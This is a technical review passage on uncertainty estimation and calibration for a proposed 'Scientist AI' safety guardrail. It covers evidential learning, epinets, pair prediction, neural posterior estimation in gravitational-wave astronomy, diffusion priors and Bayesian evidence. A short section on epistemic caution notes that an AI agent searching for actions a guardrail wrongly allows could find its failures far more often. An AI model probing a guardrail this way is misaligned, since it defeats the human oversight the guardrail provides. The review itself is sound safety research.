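Some losses in use favor reports that leave out the network's uncertainty about p, the chance of heads. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examined losses that score a value of p drawn from the distribution the network reports. For a fair coin, a report split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 has an expected log loss of 1.20 nats, while a report concentrated on 0.5 has one of 0.69. Because log loss is convex, concentrating a spread-out report on its mean always lowers the expected loss. After three heads in four flips, the report with the lowest loss on those flips is complete certainty that p is 0.75.

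The usual remedy is a penalty for reports that are far from uniform, multiplied by a constant that the developer chooses. Bengs and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 coin tosses and measured the spread of the report with the lowest loss, on a scale from 0 (certainty) to about 10 (uniform). With a constant of 0.00001, the spread was already 0 after ten tosses. With a constant of 10, it was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses.

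Intermediate constants looked more sensible, but they gave almost the same spread for a fair coin as for one that lands heads 5% of the time. With a constant of 0.5, the spreads after 100,000 tosses were 2.73 for the fair coin and 2.71 for the biased one. Under exact Bayesian inference, the biased coin's posterior would be less than half as wide as the fair coin's. A constant that suits one coin is therefore wrong for the other, and a developer would have to know the answer already to choose the right constant.

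Penalized losses of this kind are common in evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over probabilities in a single pass. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many researchers consider the approach state of the art for tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that when the approach does well on such tasks, it does so despite estimating uncertainty poorly. It can do so because detection only requires higher scores for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, whereas a guardrail requires the amount of uncertainty to be accurate. Shen and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty about the model itself, which helps but requires more computation.

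### Supplying a prior through a random input

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) get joint predictions from a network with an extra, randomly drawn input called the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives one consistent set of answers. For the coin with matching sides, half the values could give heads a probability of 1 on every toss and the other half a probability of 0. Averaging over the index correctly gives 0.5 for one head and 0.5 for two in a row. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) points out that an ensemble is a special case in which the index picks one of the member networks.

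Osband and colleagues attach a small network, called an epinet, to an ordinary large one, so that the large network need not run once for every index value. Part of the epinet is a fixed random network that acts as the prior. Its output varies with the index, and a trained part learns to correct it, so the answers for different index values should agree where the training data determine them and differ elsewhere. Osband and colleagues report better joint predictions than ensembles of hundreds of networks, with orders of magnitude less computation. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports a similarly large advantage over ensembles for an ImageNet epinet when the test data differed from the training data.

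Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* that most evaluations of epinets used simple classification tasks and models with at most 100 million parameters, and that the method had limited success elsewhere.

### Training on two answers

The impossibility argument does not apply if the data include two independent outcomes for each question, because the expected loss then depends on the probability of two heads, which differs between the coins.

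Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained networks to predict such pairs. The network predicts one answer y, then predicts the other after seeing the first. If it already has the right distribution of answers, seeing one of them doesn't help. If seeing one does help, the size of the improvement gives the variance:

variance = P(y) × [P(y again | y) − P(y)]

For heads, the reported variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 with the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 with the other coin. Johnson and colleagues proved that if a network is calibrated on pairs, the variance it reports equals its average squared error over the questions it can't tell apart. The proof needs no prior and no assumption about how the answers arise.

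They tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people chose each label. A harder version scrambled the centre of each photograph and added extra classes. The table compares the squared error that each method predicted for itself with its actual squared error:

| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted (harder) | Actual (harder) |
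|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network, trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Approximate Gaussian process, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

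The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its predicted error didn't change. The predicted errors of both networks trained on pairs tracked their actual errors much more closely, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Johnson and colleagues also trained a 19-million-parameter language model to make true statements about the digits of π. Suppose the model has learned that a digit is 7 and says "That is 7" with probability 0.2, because it could also make other true statements. If it first sees an expert say "That is 7", the probability stays at 0.2. For a model that hasn't learned the digit, the probability might rise from 0.02 to 0.2. Dividing the probability before seeing the expert's statement by the probability after gives 1 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. For a calibrated model, the average chance that a statement is false is at most one minus this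 ratio.

The share of false statements was usually slightly below that limit. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached about 10,000, typically when the model had written malformed text.

A third test is closer to what a guardrail has to do. The network learned to cross a frozen lake from accident-free examples by experts who always knew where the ice was unsafe, but the network could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the ratio was low for paths that might cross it, and a rule that rejected such paths led to safe routes.

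Estimating the risk of rare harms would require much more precision. Suppose a guardrail estimates a 0.6% risk and needs 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.4 percentage points of the true risk. Under the general bound that Johnson and colleagues use, the variance must be at most 0.05 × 0.004², or 8 × 10⁻⁷. The network would have to predict that one harmful outcome raises the probability of a second from 0.6% to no more than about 0.613%. It would have to learn this difference from the 0.6% of training pairs in which the first outcome is harmful.

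Many questions for a Scientist AI also have only one outcome. For example, we can observe only once whether it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A world model could simulate that day twice under the same theory, but the resulting variance would be only as good as the model's range of theories.

### Looking inside language models

Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models already represent the difference between lacking a fact and facing many reasonable continuations. A model may be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it doesn't know the fact, whereas "Vänern is" can reasonably continue in many ways. Nobody knows the true distribution of text, so the researchers used a larger model's predictions instead. If the small model was unsure of the next token and the larger one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as knowable.

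They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to identify these cases. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the small model and the 65-billion-parameter version as the stand-in, the probe scored 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule based on the small model's uncertainty scored 0.54. Without retraining, the same probe scored 0.88 on a question-and-answer forum and 0.79 on computer code. These tests left out borderline cases, and including them reduced accuracy on Wikipedia from about 85% to 75%.

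A second method, which needs no larger model, puts a possible continuation into the prompt as a hint and measures how readily the model copies it, much as in pair prediction. It scored about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.61 for a 30-billion-parameter one, but was close to chance on models from another family, Pythia. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

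### The interval around a Scientist AI's probability

Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to assess whether a posterior probability lies within a given interval. They treat a sentence such as "The posterior probability that this action causes harm is below 1%" as another statement for the Predictor to evaluate. Once the prior and the training data are fixed, the sentence is mathematically true or false, so unlimited computation would settle it. If the Predictor gives it a probability of 95%, the remaining uncertainty is computational. Asking about several thresholds produces an interval. If the Predictor gives a 2% probability that the posterior is below 0.3% and a 97% probability that it is below 0.8%, the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 0.8%.

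This interval would not distinguish the two coins. The exact posterior predictive for heads is 0.5 for both, so a perfect Predictor would give both an interval of zero width. A user who wants the epistemic uncertainty can ask, for example, how likely the next two tosses are to both land heads. The Predictor can output that as an ordinary probability, so it doesn't need a second-order loss.

The impossibility results don't rule out LawZero's plan, because a statement about a threshold is either true or false, and ordinary log loss can score it. But training requires knowing which statements are true, and that depends on a posterior nobody can compute. Bengio and colleagues expect their objective to enforce correct answers, because it reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior. Until it reaches zero, a network that misjudges the risk of an action may also misjudge the size of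 its error.

Ensembles and epinets mainly estimate epistemic uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues show that an ensemble can become confident in a wrong answer when its networks can't fit the data. Pair prediction on simulated cases would measure epistemic and computational uncertainty together, because seeing one outcome helps the network predict the other both when the theory is in doubt and when the network has failed to use the information in the question.

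The probes come closest to isolating computational uncertainty, although Ahdritz and colleagues call the uncertainty they measure epistemic. They say the small and large models in each family were trained on the same data, so the larger model's advantage comes mostly from size and computation. LawZero could train a similar probe to predict when averaging over many of the Explainer's statements will change the Predictor's direct answer. The probe would miss any error that appears in both the direct answer and the average.

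### Epistemic caution

The 2026 paper also defines a weaker goal than an accurate interval for every answer. Definition 4.2, "epistemic caution", concerns only answers that are more confident than the posterior justifies. For a chosen level ρ, the Predictor Q fails on a query if either of these holds, where P is the posterior:

- Q is below ρ/2 while P is above ρ
- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while P is below 1 − ρ

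With ρ = 1%, a failure at the low end means reporting a risk below 0.5% when the posterior is above 1%. A guardrail meant to block risks above 1% could use this definition if it allowed only actions rated below 0.5%. Reporting 20% when the posterior is 60% doesn't count as a failure, although the error is much larger.

The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of queries on which it fails approaches zero as training continues. Bengio and colleagues derive this caution from the convergence assumption discussed earlier, because every failure involves an error of more than ρ/2.

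For a finite amount of training, the definition allows a failure rate ε. The rate is an average over the queries the system receives in use, so it guarantees nothing about any particular query. If ε is one in a million, a system that answers a billion queries could give 1,000 overconfident answers, and all of them could concern the same unusual kind of action.

The failure rate can also depend on where the queries come from. A developer might measure one failure in a million on ordinary requests, but an AI agent searching for an action that the guardrail wrongly allows could find failures far more often. Bengio and colleagues' guarantees do not cover adversarial queries.

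## Calibration of neural posteriors in the sciences

Scientists use amortized posteriors to decide which theories to rule out, and they can often check the posteriors against a slower, trusted method. This makes the sciences the best practical test so far of whether such posteriors are calibrated.

The usual method is neural posterior estimation. A program repeatedly draws a model's unknown parameters from a prior and simulates the data they would produce. A network trained on these pairs learns to predict a distribution over the parameters from the data. For two merging black holes, the parameters include their masses and distance, and the data are the detector signals. Training minimizes log loss, which is lowest on average when the network returns the exact posterior, as with prior-data fitted networks.

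Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, gives two reasons to use such methods. The first is that sometimes nobody can calculate the likelihood. For example, a simulated universe starts from a random arrangement of matter, so the likelihood of a galaxy map is a sum over every starting arrangement that could have produced it. The second is that even when the likelihood is known, sampling with it can take too long.

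A related method, neural ratio estimation, trains a classifier to tell genuine pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones. In the wet lawn example, rain with wet grass makes up 20% of genuine pairs but only 0.2 × 0.28, or 5.6%, of shuffled ones. With equal numbers of both kinds, the correct odds that this pair is genuine are 0.2 / 0.056, or about 3.6. Wet grass raises the probability of rain by the same factor, from 0.2 to 0.71.

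Both methods have sequential versions that focus on a single observation. After a first round of training, the program simulates only parameters that are plausible under the network's current estimate, then trains the network again. This requires fewer simulations, but if the network wrongly excludes a value in one round, later rounds may never restore it.

### Overconfidence on seven benchmarks

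*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured the coverage of seven algorithms. These were neural posterior estimation, neural ratio estimation, the sequential version of each, a sequential method that learns the likelihood, and two forms of approximate Bayesian computation, an older technique that keeps the parameters whose simulated data resemble the real observation. The seven benchmarks included models of particle collisions, an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, and gravitational waves, and each had at most three parameters to infer.

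Hermans and colleagues used budgets of 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each budget, they trained five networks per amortized method and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations. They checked coverage at stated probabilities from 5% to 95%, each time using the smallest region with that probability.

Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence tended to be worse with small simulation budgets and with methods that start afresh for each observation, but a large budget didn't guarantee good coverage. Large budgets can also be impractical. For the slowest benchmark, which models streams of stars, 1,000 simulations took 11 hours on one processor core, so the largest budget would take about 60 days.

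The amortized methods tended to be less overconfident and were much easier to check. A trained network can analyse thousands of test cases quickly, whereas a sequential method has to repeat its simulations and training for each one. Evaluating an amortized method on the common benchmarks took about 200 CPU-days on average, compared with 2,800 for the others, even though the others were tested on only 300 cases per budget. A Scientist AI would share this advantage because it would also be amortized.

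Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer intervals that are too wide to ones that are too narrow. An overly narrow interval may exclude the right value and misdirect research, while an overly wide one only fails to exclude a wrong value. An overly cautious guardrail is likewise better than an overly permissive one, unless it blocks so much that nobody uses it.

### What the calibration tests can miss

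The most common check is simulation-based calibration. A researcher simulates data from known parameters, draws perhaps 999 samples from the network's posterior, and finds where the true value of one parameter ranks among them. Over many simulations, every rank should be equally common. The earlier network reported a temperature with a standard deviation of 1 when the correct figure was 2, so the true temperature would fall among the lowest 5% of its samples about 20% of the time, and among the highest 5% just as often. The chart of ranks would be U-shaped, which indicates overconfidence. A hump in the middle indicates intervals that are too wide.

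This test checks one unknown at a time. Suppose a network gives the correct distribution for the temperature at each of the two weather stations but leaves out the correlation of 0.9 between them. The network passes the test, but its 95% interval for the sum of the two temperatures contains the true sum only about 84% of the time.

Tests of accuracy with random points (TARP) can detect this error. The researcher picks a random point in parameter space and calculates the share of the network's samples that lie closer to it than the true parameters do. Over many simulations, this share should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The distance depends on all the parameters together, so a missing correlation can affect the result. It also depends on the units, so a parameter with large numerical values can dominate the distance unless the researcher rescales the parameters.

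Both tests average over many cases, so errors in different cases can cancel out. A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior will pass the rank test, and it will also pass TARP if the researcher picks the random points independently of the data. Local tests look for errors near a particular observation, but Thiele notes that they need more simulations and may be impractical.

The number of test cases also limits what a researcher can learn about calibration. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) used 200 cases for a model of a damped oscillator and found mild overconfidence for all three parameters. With 200 cases, chance alone can easily move the measured coverage of a 95% interval by three percentage points. Testing a guardrail that has to estimate one-in-1,000 risks correctly would require many thousands of cases, and they would have to resemble the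 dangerous ones.

None of these tests can detect a wrong simulator, because the test data come from the same simulator as the training data. If the lawn simulator makes it rain too often, a perfectly trained network will overestimate the chance of rain and still pass every test.

A posterior predictive check uses the real data. The researcher draws parameters from the network's posterior, runs the simulator on them and sees whether the observation looks typical of the results. If a weather simulator makes it rain too often, for example, one wet morning would still look typical, and the error would show only in a longer record. A more accurate simulator would reduce such errors, but it usually runs more slowly, which leaves fewer simulations for training and makes the network less reliable.

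### Making the intervals wider

An ensemble is the simplest remedy for an overconfident network. Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations consistently gave higher coverage than a single network did on average, though some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations helped less reliably.

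Another remedy is to change how the network is trained. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) develops a constraint called balancing, which discourages overconfident solutions. Balanced networks were often either close to calibrated or too cautious. For slow simulators, which produce little training data, the work instead uses Bayesian neural networks with a prior over the weights designed for this kind of problem. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average loss on the simulations with the worst loss over a range of similar datasets, which consistently improved coverage on standard benchmarks when simulations were scarce.

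A developer can also correct the intervals after training. If a network's intervals are half as wide as they should be, its 99.9% interval contains the true value about 90% of the time, so the developer can use that interval as the 90% interval. This corrects coverage on average but not the errors in particular cases, and it relies on the simulator being right.

Researchers now publish calibration checks routinely, and the results are mixed. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) tested networks trained on 30,000 simulations per task and found that coverage was good on most tasks but clearly too low on one in which 92 of the measurements were pure noise. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) found good calibration for three parameters of a model of human movement and overconfidence for a fourth, with some improvement when the training set grew from 3,000 to 30,000 simulations. Thiele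 considers getting accurate posteriors from limited simulations the most important unsolved problem in the field, and expects the methods to be trusted as much as traditional ones only once researchers solve it.

### Gravitational waves in seconds

Amortized inference has had its clearest success in gravitational-wave astronomy, where simulations are comparatively plentiful. When two black holes merge, detectors may pick up a faint signal, from which astronomers want to infer the black holes' masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. Standard samplers simulate millions of signals for each event, which can take hours to months.

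*Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINGO, a network that infers all 15 parameters. Training it on five million simulated signals took about ten days on one graphics card. DINGO also receives an estimate of the detectors' current noise, so it doesn't need retraining when the noise changes. On eight real events, it took about 20 seconds per event, compared with about a day for the standard sampler.

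The two methods agreed closely. Dax and colleagues compared their answers for each parameter using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats. The average difference was 0.0009 nats, while two runs of the standard sampler with different random seeds differ by about 0.0007. On two of the eight events, every parameter stayed within 0.002 nats, the usual limit for a difference too small to matter. On the other six, one to three parameters exceeded that limit.

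Running the slow standard sampler to check each of a neural network's answers would cancel the time saved by using the network. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the network's posterior as a proposal and corrects it with importance weights. The weights use a likelihood that can be computed from the physics for any set of parameters, independently of the network. For one event, the network's posterior for a combination of the two masses differed from the standard sampler's by 0.053 nats. After weighting, the largest difference for any parameter was 0.0022 nats.

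The weights also show when the network has failed. The sample efficiency is their effective sample size divided by the number of samples drawn. Across 42 events, its median was 10.9% with one signal model and 4.4% with a more detailed one, for which standard samplers would have needed several months per event. Events with known data problems often had low efficiency. Efficiency fell to about 0.001% on a burst of detector noise with no signal, and to about 0.01% on data researchers had deliberately corrupted to mislead the network.

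A sampler can have high efficiency and still miss part of the posterior, like the one that never proposed the sprinkler. DINGO has some protection against this because log loss is mode-covering. Dax and colleagues compared its estimates of the log evidence with a standard sampler's for two events, and found them 0.09 and 0.15 nats lower. Missing 9% and 14% of the posterior would produce gaps of that size, but the standard sampler's own error was about 0.1 nats. For the second event, they also used the standard sampler's results as the starting point for a weighted estimate, which agreed with DINGO's to about 0.01 nats. That is strong evidence that DINGO missed no large region, though Dax and colleagues note that the two estimates aren't fully independent. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would have to rule out omissions of about 1%, which is the limit of what this comparison can detect.

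### Longer signals and faster rivals

Merging neutron stars produce signals that last for minutes, and astronomers want to point telescopes at them before their light fades. In *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Dax, Green and colleagues cut the time needed to infer all 17 parameters to one second. Average efficiencies ranged from 31% to 48.5% across four sets of tests. The estimated sky regions were typically 30% smaller than those from BAYESTAR, the fast approximate method astronomers use for alerts.

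They called the full problem too hard for existing networks and used known physics to divide it. A rough estimate of one combination of the masses predicts most of the signal's oscillation. Removing that oscillation leaves a much simpler signal, and the network only has to cover a narrow range of masses around the estimate. Roulet, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *A domain-optimized machine-learning tool for gravitational wave inference*, built more physics into their network and trained it in about a day. However, the median efficiency was only 1%, and the signals were simplified.

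Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) made the method more general in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*. Earlier networks each worked with one set of detectors and one range of frequencies, so the paper's experiments would have required 94 of them. They instead trained a single transformer for 9.5 days on eight graphics cards. Its median efficiency on 48 real events was 4.2%, compared with 1.4% for a simpler baseline. On simulated events, the median fell from 26.9% with one detector to 6.8% with two and 3.3% with three. Information from additional detectors narrows the posterior, which makes it harder for the network to match. A Scientist AI may have the same difficulty, because it would condition on far more data than three detectors supply.

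Neural posteriors still fail often enough to matter. *BilbyFlow* (2026) had an efficiency above 1% on 29 of 38 real events, which took between three minutes and an hour and a half each. The other nine had far lower efficiencies and could take up to 35 hours each. A version of DINGO for LISA, a planned space detector, reached efficiencies of 50% and 12% on two simulated signals in *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026). On a third, its efficiency was only 0.05%, which left the equivalent of ten samples.

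Where amortization works, it makes new kinds of study possible. In *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, Su, Yang and Wang (2026) added six parameters that allow for departures from Einstein's theory. Analysing two events took 38 minutes and 4.4 hours, including the weighting, compared with 177 and 238 hours for a standard sampler. The first event showed a slight departure. To find out whether noise could explain it, Su and colleagues analysed 1,000 events simulated under Einstein's theory, and 11.5% of them showed a departure at least as large. At 177 hours per event, the standard sampler would have taken about 20 years to analyse them.

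Conventional methods are also getting faster. *Ab Initio Real-Time Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation* (Yallup, Prathaban and colleagues, 2026) redesigns a standard sampler for graphics cards. The sampler analyses a neutron-star signal in a median of 12 minutes on one card, or 89 seconds with compressed data, and needs no training. DINGO is still much faster once trained, but the training takes a lot of computation. Ignoring differences between graphics cards, the time Kofler and colleagues spent on training would be enough for about 9,000 of these 12-minute analyses. Astronomers had confidently detected only 390 gravitational waves by July 2026. Amortization is therefore worthwhile mainly when answers are needed within seconds or researchers want thousands of them. A general question-answering system would meet both conditions.

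Astronomers have been slower to change their public alerts. *Likelihood-free inference for gravitational-wave data analysis and public alerts* (2025) found that a neural method located black-hole mergers as well as BAYESTAR did. In the detectors' fourth observing run, the alert system still used BAYESTAR to make sky maps, according to *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (2026).

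### Diffusion models as priors

DINGO infers about 20 numbers, but reconstructing a medical scan or an image of a black hole can require inferring a million pixels. Nobody can write down a good prior for such images, so researchers learn one by training a diffusion model on examples. They then combine this prior with a forward model, which calculates what the instrument would record for any given image.

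At each step from random noise to a finished image, the diffusion model estimates the direction in which the current noisy image, x_t, becomes more probable. To sample the posterior given a measurement y, the direction has to change according to Bayes' rule:

slope of log P(x_t | y) = slope of log P(x_t) + slope of log P(y | x_t)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second term is hard to compute because the forward model applies to clean images and x_t is still noisy. Computing P(y | x_t) exactly would require averaging over every clean image that x_t might turn into. In 2022, Hyungjin Chung and colleagues proposed a shortcut called diffusion posterior sampling, which applies the forward model to a single image, the network's estimate of the average clean image.

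The shortcut can go wrong when the possible clean images differ. Suppose the "image" is one number, either +1 or −1, and the instrument records its square with a typical error of 0.1. Partway through sampling, the network gives +1 a 60% chance. If the instrument reads 1, both values fit equally well, so the reading should leave that chance at 60%. But the shortcut squares the network's average guess, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, to get 0.04. This is almost ten typical errors away from the reading, so the shortcut pushes the sample toward +1 to reduce the mismatch.

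A better approximation can't solve the problem in general. In 2024, Shivam Gupta and colleagues proved that some priors are easy to sample with a diffusion model even though no algorithm can quickly sample the posterior after a measurement. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are quick to compute but slow to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

For example, a program can easily generate two large prime numbers together with their product. If the measurement reveals only the product, a sample from the posterior has to contain the two primes, and finding them is believed to be very slow on an ordinary computer. Under a stronger assumption, Gupta and colleagues showed that essentially no method is faster than drawing from the prior and discarding every draw that doesn't fit the measurement. Like the earlier hardness theorems, this one describes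 the worst case, and knee scans are not designed to be hard to invert.

Practical results are better than the theorem might suggest. InverseBench (Hongkai Zheng et al., 2025) compares 14 methods that use diffusion priors with specialist methods on five scientific problems, including medical scans, black-hole images and seismology. The diffusion methods generally did well when suitable training images were available. However, the benchmark mainly scores how closely a reconstruction matches the true image, and a method can score well even if its posterior is far too narrow. The results are therefore weak evidence of calibration.

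Training can avoid the shortcut. In 2024, Siddarth Venkatraman, Bengio and colleagues adapted trajectory balance, the GFlowNet loss, to diffusion models. They start with a copy of the prior model and train it with

loss = [log(Z × P_new) − log(score × P_prior)]²

P_new and P_prior are the probabilities that the new model and the original one take a given route from noise to a finished image, and the score measures how well that image fits the measurement. If the loss is zero on every route, the new model samples the exact posterior. The score applies only to finished images, so the method never has to estimate P(y | x_t). Venkatraman and colleagues used it for images, text and control problems. But training takes extra computation for each new target unless the network also takes the measurement as an input. Training can also still miss modes that the model never samples.

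### What carries over to a Scientist AI

DINGO's results depend on a simulator that physicists trust, because Einstein's equations and a model of the detector noise predict the data for any set of parameters. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design would learn its simulator, the world model, from data. Researchers could run the rank test and TARP on cases drawn from that world model. This would be a good test of whether the inference machine agrees with the world model, but it wouldn't show whether the world model is accurate.

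The importance weights would also be less informative. In the gravitational-wave tests, they exposed corrupted data because the likelihood came from physics, not from the network being tested. In a Scientist AI, learned networks would supply both the proposed explanation and much of its score, so the efficiency could stay high if the explanation and the score contained the same mistake.

The problems also differ in size. DINGO's unknowns are a fixed list of 15 to 21 numbers, and even then its developers had to use the structure of the signals to handle longer ones. A Scientist AI would have to infer which unknowns matter, and would have no equation for dividing up an arbitrary question.

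LawZero could still use these methods for subjects that have trusted simulators, such as orbital mechanics or electronic circuits, by measuring the Predictor's coverage on thousands of cases and comparing the Predictor's answers with those of a slow sampler. Good coverage on circuits would be encouraging, but only indirect evidence about its coverage on questions that have no simulator, such as whether an AI agent's plan will cause harm.

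## Scoring rival theories and causal graphs

DINGO assumes one theory of gravity and infers the values of its unknowns. A Scientist AI would also have to weigh rival theories against each other. To do that, it would need each theory's marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all possible values of the theory's unknowns.

Take two theories about a coin. The first is that the coin is fair. The second is that its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The table gives the probability of one particular sequence of ten flips under each theory:

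| Heads in ten flips | Fair coin | Unknown chance, best setting | Unknown chance, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00098 | 0.00119 | 0.00043 |
| 9 | 0.00098 | 0.0387 | 0.0091 |

With six heads, the best setting of the flexible theory (a 0.6 chance of heads) fits slightly better than a fair coin. But many of its other settings fit much worse, so the evidence favours the fair coin by 2.3 to 1. With nine heads, the evidence favours the flexible theory by 9.3 to 1. Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds.

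Needless flexibility therefore lowers a theory's score without anyone adding a penalty by hand. A theory compatible with many datasets has to divide its probability among them, which leaves less for the one observed. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the penalty as an Occam factor, roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. For six heads it is 0.00043 / 0.00119, or 0.36.

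Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the evidence, where an error of 3 nats changes the odds by a factor of e³, or about 20. Suppose one theory predicts that an action will certainly cause harm, its only rival predicts no harm, and the first has a posterior probability of 10%. If the system underestimates the first theory's log evidence by 3 nats, it will calculate that probability as 0.55%. The guardrail described earlier allows any action with an estimated probability of harm below 0.6%, so it would allow this one.

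### Estimating the evidence

The coin's evidence has a simple formula, but the evidence for most realistic theories doesn't and has to be estimated. One way is to draw settings from the prior and average their likelihoods, but with many unknowns, almost every draw fits the data so badly that the average is useless.

The harmonic mean estimator computes the evidence from posterior samples, which an MCMC run may already have produced. The posterior average of 1/likelihood equals 1/evidence. But for the coin, that average has infinite variance and depends heavily on rare samples near 0 and 1, where 1/likelihood is enormous. An estimate can look stable for a long time and then jump. It can also miss the penalty for flexibility. Widening the prior range of an unknown temperature from 10 degrees to 1,000 lowers the evidence about a hundredfold, or 4.6 nats. The posterior samples hardly change,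 so in practice the estimate hardly changes either.

Thermodynamic integration raises the likelihood to a power that increases from 0 to 1, which moves the target gradually from the prior to the posterior. An MCMC run at each power measures the average log-likelihood, and the area under the resulting curve is the log evidence. For six heads in ten flips, the curve rises from −10 to −7.2 and the area is −7.7, the logarithm of 0.00043. The method needs a reliable run at every power. If a narrow mode appears abruptly, as in the earlier tempering example, the curve jumps, and widely spaced powers give the wrong area.

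Nested sampling starts with N settings drawn from the prior. It repeatedly discards the one with the lowest likelihood and draws a replacement with a higher likelihood. Each replacement shrinks the remaining share of the prior by about 1/N, so the method can add up likelihood times share as it goes. If the data narrow each of 100 unknowns to about a third of its prior range, the share shrinks by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰. With 2,500 settings, that takes about 250,000 replacements, and each one requires a search for a setting whose likelihood exceeds a rising threshold. Jeffrey and Wandelt (2023), in *Evidence Networks*, say the method becomes onerous beyond about 100 unknowns.

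Their alternative avoids the average altogether. A program simulates equal numbers of datasets from two theories, and a network learns to output a number f for each dataset. If P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of the dataset under the two theories, the expected loss is proportional to

P₁ × e^(−f/2) + P₀ × e^(f/2)

This is lowest when f = log(P₁/P₀), the log Bayes factor. The network never sees the theories' unknowns, so their number doesn't directly matter.

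Jeffrey and Wandelt tested the method on simulated time series with 100 unknowns, for which they could calculate the exact answer. Averaging four networks trained on a million examples gave a typical error of about 0.02 in the log Bayes factor. The networks were consistently more accurate than nested sampling, although they used about 1% as many simulated datasets as nested sampling used likelihood calculations. When no exact answer exists, a researcher can check the network's calibration on more simulated datasets.

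This is impressive for comparing two theories that both have simulators. It helps less when a Scientist AI must choose among 2³⁰⁰ theories, because a network can't train on examples of each one. Extreme odds are also hard to check. When the true odds are a million to one, the less likely theory produces only about one in a million such datasets, so even a large test set may contain no example of it.

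### When the evidence favours the worse predictor

Developers also use the evidence to choose between machine-learning models, in the hope that the model with the highest evidence will predict new data best. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this can be misleading. They write the evidence as a chain of predictions:

P(data) = P(first point) × P(second | first) × P(third | first two) × …

The early predictions depend mostly on the prior, and they count as much as the later ones. A model that starts out vague but learns quickly can therefore have low evidence and still predict well.

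In one test by Lotfi and colleagues, the data were 100 noisy points on a curve made of waves with nine frequencies. A model with all nine frequencies had a log evidence of 28.9, while a model with only three had 53.8. The difference gives odds of more than 60 billion to one in favour of the three-frequency model, although the nine-frequency model predicted new points better once it was fitted to about 50. The evidence favoured the simpler model until there were 297 points. Giving the nine-frequency model a prior under which high frequencies were likely to be weaker corrected this. Lotfi and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later predictions.

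In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues found a similar problem with 25 image-recognition networks. With a narrow prior over the weights, networks with higher estimated evidence tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened, the relationship reversed, even though the networks' accuracy barely changed. The Laplace approximation used to estimate the evidence was part of the problem, because it covers only one mode and heavily penalizes networks with many weights. Lotfi and colleagues wrote that no sampling method at the time had successfully estimated the evidence for models with millions of parameters.

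*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) replies that high evidence comes with mathematical guarantees about performance on new data if the inference is correct, and says the debate is far from over. Lotfi and colleagues themselves endorse using the evidence to compare fixed hypotheses. For example, general relativity scores highly on Mercury's orbit because it rules out many other orbits the planet could have had.

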